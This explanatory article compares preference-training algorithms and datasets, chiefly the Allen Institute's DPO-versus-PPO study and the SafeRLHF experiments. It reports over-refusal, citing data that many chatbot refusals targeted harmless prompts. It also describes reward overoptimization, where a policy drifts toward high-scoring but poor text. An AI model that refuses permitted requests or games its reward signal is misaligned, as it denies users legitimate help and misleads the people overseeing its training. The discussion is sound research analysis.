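# Does the preference optimization algorithm matter as much as the preference data?

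## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This gives the network knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. Imitation training, which usually comes next, and preference training then turn the network into an assistant that answers in a consistent tone and refuses some requests. Preference training became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

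A developer's two main choices are the preference data and the algorithm that uses it to update the model. Choosing the data means deciding which prompts and responses to include and whose judgements to collect. Most early work used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) arrived in 2023 as a simpler replacement, and several variants followed. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the data and the algorithm in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and attributed the largest improvements to better data and smaller ones to the algorithm. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the algorithms work, because several of them are designed to achieve the same goal in different ways.

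This late phase of training now uses other signals besides preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers preference training alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem. Developers still rely on preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

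The basic record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of tides for a ten-year-old. One response describes the Moon pulling on the ocean, and the other opens with gradients of gravitational potential. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, picks the first response, which is then labelled "chosen", while the other is labelled "rejected". The record usually doesn't include why the annotator preferred that response or how strongly.

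Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first and teaches the model to imitate example responses, token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for the preference training that follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed roughly one judgement in four, and that noise is in the data whichever algorithm is used.

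To learn from such judgements, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gap between the two scores is 0, each response wins 50% of the time. The higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

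A reward model estimates these scores. It is a language model whose final layer produces a single number in place of a next word, and it trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response one point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores it one point lower, 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues checked how far such a model carries over to other people by training on four groups of labelers and testing on a fifth. It predicted the preferences of the labelers it had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the new group 69.6% of the time.

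Bradley-Terry scores assume a single scale of preference, which is a simplification. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the scores can't represent either of these patterns.

### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Given a score for every response, the obvious aim is a model whose responses score high. Pursued without restraint, that aim fails, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and a policy (the language model in training) can drift to text that scores well and reads badly, a problem known as overoptimization. The standard objective therefore charges a price for drifting:

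$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses the policy generates. The coefficient β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

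This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and rewards of 1 and 0. If β = 0.5, the better response gets weight 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and the worse one gets 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The objective is then 0.72, which is the expected reward of 0.88 minus a KL penalty of 0.16. Always giving the better response would raise the expected reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.35, lowering the objective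 to 0.65. Keeping the reference probabilities would incur no penalty, but the objective would be only 0.50. The optimal probability of the better response would be above 0.999 with β = 0.1 and only 0.62 with β = 2.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text because it is a sum over every response the model could write. PPO and DPO are two ways to avoid computing it.

### PPO, step by step

PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the training code cannot differentiate the reward through sampling, so it estimates the direction of improvement from samples.

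1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. From that reward the code subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
3. A value network, a further model that trains alongside the policy, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing its predictions with what actually followed gives the token's advantage $A$: how much better that token turned out than expected.
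4. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so.
5. The code takes several such steps on one batch, then discards the batch and collects new responses from the changed policy.

The "proximal" in the name refers to a limit on step 4. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

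$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with positive advantage once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops rewarding decreases for a token with negative advantage once the probability falls to 0.8 times its old value. If the policy has moved the wrong way, for instance by making a token with negative advantage more likely, the minimum ensures that clipping does not weaken the correction. Clipping discourages large changes in each update, while the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model overall.

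This process requires a lot of computing resources because it uses four models (policy, reference, reward and value) and the policy has to generate text throughout training. It worked well enough that labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek team introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes PPO's value network. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, adds the KL penalty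 directly to the loss. Lambert notes that many later adaptations for reasoning tasks drop the penalty.

### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and its exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

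Any reward function can thus be recovered from its optimal policy, except for the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel.

In the two-response example, the optimal policy had probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, against reference values of 0.5. The first term of the formula, β times the log-ratio, is 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the worse. Both are 0.72 below the true rewards of 1 and 0. This offset is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels when we subtract one term from the other, so the difference is exactly 1, the true gap.

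What remains is to put the policy in training where the optimal policy stood and to fit it to the preference pairs, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_c - h_r)\big)$$

Here $h_c$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and $h_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

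At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training, with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about seven times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one is a twentieth as probable. The quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.38, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

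The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response would have become less probable than it was at the start. This side effect is called likelihood displacement.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that, in their own tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. The two methods are equivalent when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences and training reaches the optimum they share. Both conditions are harder to meet with a finite dataset, so the choice of method can still matter.

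*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes one way in which DPO and PPO differ. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to another 80% of the time, but the dataset holds only one judgement of that pair, so the observed preference is 100%. Bradley-Terry can match 100% only with an infinite gap in reward, which drives the rejected response's probability to zero however large β is. PPO's objective has the same flaw in theory, but in practice the reward model never fits the data that closely, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at its final solution, whereas PPO applies the penalty at every training step.

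### The variants

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces DPO's loss, which always rewards a wider gap, with the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. The pair above, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, is exactly at the target, so IPO would not widen the gap further, while DPO would. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that with a fixed target, a policy can bring the IPO loss to zero and still rank a pair incorrectly if the reference model favored the rejected response by more than the target.

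Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses labelled good or bad, instead of pairs. It weighs good and bad examples unequally, based on the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a set margin. Dividing by length is meant to counter wordiness, since preference-trained models tend to become wordy.

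Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also needs no reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its loss is the sum of an ordinary imitation term for the chosen response and a term that compares the odds the policy assigns to the chosen and rejected responses.

### Where the responses come from

PPO and DPO also differ in where their training responses come from, a difference that does not appear in their loss functions. PPO is normally online, meaning that the policy generates new responses at every step and the reward model scores them. DPO is normally offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. In the DPO pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the reference model generates the response pairs, but developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models. Their results then depend on coverage,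 which is how far the data include the kinds of response that the trained policy might give.

DPO's formula does not require old data. A developer can periodically pause training, sample new responses from the current policy, have a reward model pick the better and worse ones, and continue DPO on the new pairs. This training is semi-online, and its best-known form is iterative DPO. Refreshing the responses at every step would make DPO fully online.

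A comparison of PPO with DPO therefore changes at least two things, the update rule and the source of the responses. Ivison and colleagues gave both algorithms the same preference pairs, but their PPO runs also learned from text that the policy wrote during training. If PPO does better in such a comparison, the gain could come from the algorithm or from the fresher data. Which matters more then depends on whether the policy's text counts as part of the algorithm or as data, and only experiments that vary the source of the responses separately can distinguish the two effects.

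### Three yardsticks for "matters more"

Even with the factors cleanly separated, "data matter more than the algorithm" can mean several things. The results of Ivison and colleagues can be used to distinguish these meanings. Their model scored 56.8 after SFT, averaged over six categories of benchmarks, from factuality to safety.

The simplest way to compare the effects of data and algorithm is by spread, the best result among the options tested minus the worst. Across fourteen datasets, all with DPO, the average score ran from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on five of the datasets gained 0.7 points on average. By this measure, data matter far more than the algorithm. But the two lowest scores came from datasets of votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare chatbots, and training on either one left the model worse than it had been before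 preference training. Without those two datasets, the spread is 4.8 points, about half. The spread therefore depends on how bad the worst option tested is, even if the best stays the same. Including a badly tuned PPO run could likewise make the algorithm look decisive. The spread also usually grows with the number of options, and this comparison has fourteen datasets but only two algorithms.

For a developer with a working recipe, the gain over a sensible default is a more useful measure. Suppose the default is DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human judgements. That combination scored 57.8 in the comparison of algorithms. Switching to UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for several aspects of each response, adds 3.2 points, while switching to PPO adds 0.1. If the developer already uses UltraFeedback, the best dataset in the study, switching to another of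 the datasets would not help, but switching to PPO adds 1.2 points. This measure leaves out terrible options, but the result depends on the developer's starting point, and a sensible default in 2024 may not be one two years later.

The last measure is the interaction between the two factors, meaning how much the algorithm's effect depends on the data. PPO's advantage was 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, which hints at an interaction. If the interaction is strong, neither factor has a single effect that can be ranked against the other's, and an experiment that compares algorithms on one dataset shows only what happens on that dataset. Measuring the interaction requires running every algorithm on every dataset, preferably several times, because the gap of about one point between PPO's two advantages could easily be noise.

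## The Allen Institute's comparison of fourteen datasets and two algorithms

The scores behind those yardsticks come from the study that writers most often cite for the claim that data matters more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, started nearly every run from Tülu 2 13B, which is Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 after SFT. They trained copies of it with DPO on fourteen preference datasets, using the same settings each time. People had labelled six of the datasets, language models had produced another six, and the other two came from votes on answers posted to websites. The datasets ranged from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs. Two of them share the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses but use different scores to pick the better response.

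They also ran PPO on five of the datasets. For each, they trained a reward model on exactly the pairs DPO had used and took the training prompts from the same dataset. To save computing time, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, for both algorithms. The Chatbot Arena set had only 20,465 pairs.

The eleven benchmarks fall into six categories, which count equally in the overall average. The safety category combines two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts how many of the model's continuations are toxic. XSTest mixes 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. GPT-4 judges whether each response is a refusal, and the score is higher when a model refuses the harmful requests without refusing the harmless ones.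 On XSTest, a model that never refused would score 0, and one that always refused would score about 62 out of 100.

Before preference training, Tülu 2 scored 85.3 on XSTest and averaged 91.8 across XSTest and ToxiGen, which implies that only about 2% of its ToxiGen continuations were toxic. Preference training could therefore lower the safety score far more than it could raise it.

### What changed with the dataset

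The range of results under DPO differed greatly from one category to another:

| Category | Before preference training | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.1 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 |

UltraFeedback produced the best results in truthfulness, instruction following and reasoning. Preference data had much more effect on how the model answered than on its factual knowledge. No dataset changed factuality, which the study measured with exam questions, by as much as one point.

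The best datasets for safety, HH-RLHF and the synthetic dataset Nectar, each raised the score by 1.3 points. The only large falls came from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the worse of which lowered the score by 33.7 points. With the other twelve datasets, safety scores stayed between 89.5 and 93.1, so the choice among them made little difference to safety.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain UltraFeedback's gain in truthfulness. The original dataset included prompts from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to measure truthfulness, but Ivison and colleagues used a version without them. They also trained one model only on 811 of the TruthfulQA prompts, and its truthfulness fell slightly, to 55.7.

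A small change in how UltraFeedback's pairs were constructed raised the trained model's average score by as much as the average gain from PPO. GPT-4 had rated each response on several aspects and also given it an overall score. The model averaged 60.3 when the overall score decided which response was "chosen", and 61.0 when the mean of the aspect ratings did. Ivison and colleagues credit the separate ratings, and note that HelpSteer, which also has them, did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs.

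A fault in the data may explain part of that 0.7-point difference. Argilla, the company whose edition of UltraFeedback the study used, had found very bad answers with the top overall score of 10 and had narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Switching to the mean of the ratings changed the chosen response in about half of all cases. Argilla did not settle which score would work better with the faulty scores repaired. If the edition used in the study still contained them, some of the gain came from removing errors.

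Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into three groups by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, with 10,000 prompts in each group. Training on responses from the strongest models, such as GPT-4, gave an average of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. They conclude that the judgements matter more than the quality of the responses. Their results support this only weakly, since changing the group of models moved the average by up to 0.8 points and changing the scoring method moved it by 0.7.

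The number of pairs had an effect of similar size. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the DPO model's average from 57.8 to 56.7, mostly because truthfulness fell 11 points. Cutting Nectar from about 180,000 pairs to the same number lowered it from 59.2 to 58.4. On both datasets, DPO with all the pairs scored higher than PPO with the reduced set. PPO's advantage therefore holds when both algorithms use the same amount of labelled data, and a developer with plenty of labelled data but limited computing time might do better to run DPO on all of it.

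### Why Chatbot Arena votes damaged safety

DPO on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 release and to 58.1 with the 2024 release. With both releases, instruction following rose from 44.2 to almost 51, close to UltraFeedback's 52.8, so a developer who tested only instruction following would have considered these runs successful.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses, but a dislike of refusals would explain the votes at least as well. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) started from 57,477 Arena comparisons, apparently the same 2024 release, and kept the nearly 50,000 that had a single prompt. A classifier identified the responses that refused on ethical grounds. These refusals won 8% of all their comparisons and 4% of those against normal answers, while normal answers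 won 36% of theirs overall.

Many of these refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the refused prompts, and the others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But users also disliked refusals of the flagged prompts. Those refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for refusals of the other prompts.

Ivison and colleagues dropped ties, so their DPO runs used only votes with a winner. By Pasch's figures, an ethical refusal lost about 86% of such votes. Such refusals were therefore the rejected response in roughly 1,350 pairs, or 4% of the 34,269 pairs in the 2024 training set. These pairs consistently reward compliance and could plausibly account for much of the fall in safety. Neither study retrained a model without them, so the connection remains an inference. The safety score combines XSTest and ToxiGen, so it is also unclear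 how much each contributed to the fall.

Offensive text in the data may have contributed. LMSYS, the group behind the site, said in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) that it had kept offensive conversations so that researchers could study them, and that the data were not meant for training chatbots without suitable filtering. Ivison and colleagues describe removing multi-turn conversations, ties and malformed examples, but no filter for offensive content. Their result therefore applies to votes without that filter, and filtered votes might do less harm.

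Records of ordinary chatbot use also suggest that refusals discourage users, though less consistently. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched conversation logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

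Labels that favour helpfulness over safety don't always do this kind of damage. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with several reward models. Two general-purpose scorers matched the dataset's labels about three-quarters of the time, while one trained for safety matched them 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Yet Tülu 2's safety score barely changed after DPO on UltraFeedback, ending at 91.9.

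### Where PPO's lead comes from

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, but its lead in safety came almost entirely from one of them:

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
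| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Ivison and colleagues report that models trained with PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher on safety than those trained with DPO. That lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher. On the other four datasets it scored an average of 0.2 points lower. Even with PPO, training on the Arena data lowered the model's safety score by 12 points, roughly half the drop with DPO. The algorithm made a large difference to safety only where the data were harmful, and leaving out the Arena data would have preserved safety better than switching to PPO did.

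The Arena result also raises PPO's overall lead. In the five categories other than safety, the Arena model trained with PPO was 0.9 points behind its DPO counterpart. Leaving out safety for all five datasets reduces PPO's average lead from 0.7 points to about 0.35. Ivison and colleagues describe the 0.7-point lead as statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five pairs of averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. Without Chatbot Arena, the p-value rises to about 0.11, although four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

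PPO's advantage was more consistent in coding, where it beat DPO on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Its largest leads again came where DPO had lowered the score. Training on Nectar with DPO reduced the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while training on the same pairs with PPO left it nearly unchanged at 45.6. But PPO also raised truthfulness less on Nectar, to 60.1 compared with 68.1 for DPO.

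One possible explanation is that PPO kept the model closer to its starting point, which would weaken both the good and bad effects of the data. DPO trained on the pairs three times, whereas the reward model used for PPO trained on them only once. The UltraFeedback results don't fit this explanation, because PPO did better there in every category except safety, where the two tied. Lambert, a co-author of the study, wrote on his slides for a July 2024 talk, *Fine-tuning a "good" model with PPO*, that "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

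PPO's advantage over DPO may come partly from training on responses written by the current policy. Generating text took up more than 95% of PPO's training time, so the researchers tried a faster setup in which the policy wrote 512 responses at a time instead of 64. Later updates in each batch therefore used text from a slightly outdated policy. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0.

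That comparison also hints at how noisy these results are, because the PPO setup that scored 61.7 there scored 62.2 in the main comparison. Ivison and colleagues don't explain the half-point difference, which is equal to most of PPO's average gain of 0.7. If two runs of the same recipe can differ by that much, PPO's leads of 0.1 on HH-RLHF and 0.3 on Nectar can't be distinguished from zero.

PPO's gains also required much more training time. Training on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO, but about three days with PPO, plus some 10 hours for the reward model.

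### Better reward models and different prompts

PPO also lets developers change the reward model and the prompts to which the policy responds. The study varied both. It compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, with each size trained on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs.

Two direct tests measured their quality. RewardBench checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In the best-of-16 test, the SFT model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one to submit. The researchers then used each reward model for PPO and tested the resulting policy, including on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

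| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Adding the mixture to the 13B reward model's training data raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it was 0.6 points worse. Only the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy's overall average, by 0.6 points, and much of that came from a 5-point gain on GSM8K. This 70B model also scored 12.6 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B model trained on UltraFeedback, although Ivison and colleagues write that larger reward models did not do better on that benchmark. Their claim holds only for the models trained on the mixture.

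The best-of-16 results suggest that PPO did not make full use of the reward models, which could often identify a correct solution among several. When the 70B mixture reward model picked among 16 answers from the SFT model, GSM8K accuracy was 67.5%. After PPO training with the same reward model, the policy reached only 51.5% when answering once.

Extending the researchers' best run from one pass over the prompts to three didn't solve the problem. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, kept rising. But performance on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass, and GSM8K accuracy peaked after one. This is a mild case of overoptimization. Since GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, a developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have missed it.

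Changing the prompts helped when the researchers targeted one skill. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70B reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 62%, from 46% for the SFT model. But the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it judged unfamiliar prompts poorly. For a general assistant, adding maths and coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

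Switching to the mixed prompts had a much larger effect on a newer base model. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their work on Llama 3 8B, where the SFT model averaged 61.3. PPO with a 70B reward model raised the average to 65.8, but with the mixed prompts it was only 58.9, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. This 6.9-point drop in the average compares with 0.4 points on Llama 2 with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. It is also larger than the 4.8-point gap between the best and worst DPO datasets, excluding Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept their Llama 2 settings, and with only one run it is hard to say whether the prompts or unstable training caused the fall.

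The text also contradicts the table on Llama 3. In the text, DPO performed better than PPO, but in the table PPO is ahead, 64.9 to 64.1, with an 8B reward model. Lambert gave a possible explanation in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, where he wrote that PPO had been less successful on other base models than on Llama 2.

### How far the result carries

Later accounts have overstated the contrast between the effects of data and algorithm. Raheja and Pochhi summarize the study as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. The 8% is the gain over the SFT model in truthfulness and instruction following, so it compares good preference data with no preference training. The 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in maths. Raheja and Pochhi also write that DPO can match PPO when the data are good, but PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset in the study, was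 as large as on any other.

Lambert's own summary makes a fair comparison. Starting from the SFT model, DPO on HH-RLHF adds 1.3 points, switching the dataset to UltraFeedback adds another 2.9, and then switching the algorithm to PPO adds 1.2. The gap between the effects of dataset and algorithm is larger if the switch to PPO comes first. With equal-sized datasets, switching the algorithm then adds 0.1 points and switching the dataset adds 4.3.

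The same Interconnects post contains Lambert's often-repeated remark that algorithm variants normally differ less than popular datasets do. He called this a finding "in-between-the-lines" of the study. It is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it for the many variants of DPO because it tested only DPO and PPO.

They also did limited tuning. For DPO, they tried three values of β and three learning rates in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used one setting for all fourteen datasets. They chose β = 0.01, a weak KL penalty. A higher β or a single pass over the pairs might have reduced the damage from Chatbot Arena, so some of the apparent effect of the data could come from the settings. PPO may also have performed below its potential. Lambert wrote that people in industry had privately told him that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", but he didn't say on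 which tests.

The study dates from June 2024 and relies almost entirely on one 13-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 generation. It used public datasets available at the time, and its tests were only in English. Stronger models make different mistakes, and better datasets have since appeared, so the exact gaps it found are unlikely to hold for newer models and datasets.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, repeated the dataset comparison on newer models. They trained eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five public datasets, using DPO with fixed settings, and averaged the scores on fourteen benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst datasets ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. UltraFeedback no longer came first. The preference data from Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 2, beat it on all eight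 models, by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

These gaps are close to the 4.8 points that Ivison and colleagues found without Chatbot Arena, although the benchmarks differ and Djuhera and colleagues did not equalize dataset sizes. Size alone can't explain their results, since a filtered mixture with 30% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 set beat it on every model. They did not run PPO or use a safety benchmark, so their work supports the finding that datasets differ substantially but does not test PPO's lead or the safety results on newer models.

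## PPO and DPO on the SafeRLHF data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest early case that the algorithm matters. It reported a 44-point gap in safety between models trained with PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs, whereas PPO led by less than a point on average in the Allen Institute's study. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, also compared the algorithms on general dialogue and programming problems, and concluded that PPO was better throughout.

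### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

The safety experiments used the SafeRLHF dataset, which has about 30,000 pairs of responses, mostly to prompts that invite harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how crowdworkers labelled such pairs in two stages. They first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Then they judged which response was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could therefore be judged both more helpful and more harmful than the other response.

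DPO needs a single chosen response in each pair, so Xu and colleagues merged the helpfulness and safety labels. They chose the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe response therefore train the model to avoid harm, and only pairs of two safe responses train it to be helpful. When both responses are unsafe, DPO still trains the model to prefer one of them.

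The labels on those pairs in which both responses are unsafe are also likely to be the noisiest. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a related dataset with the same two-stage labelling, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two responses was more harmful.

### Repairing DPO step by step

Xu and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with example responses. DPO on the merged pairs did poorly, so they changed the starting model and the data one step at a time:

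| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without doubly unsafe pairs | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, without doubly safe pairs either | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
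| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Helpfulness is a reward model's average score, measured relative to Beaver, the model that Dai and colleagues released.

The first repair, fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before running DPO, raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the model and the preference data, but imitating safe responses is itself safety training. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for an SFT version of Llama 2, which appears to be the fine-tuned model before DPO. If so, imitation alone accounts for a gain of more than 10 points. The original mismatch may also have been modest, because Dai and colleagues generated the responses with the model they were training, which started as a Llama model that had itself been fine-tuned on Alpaca.

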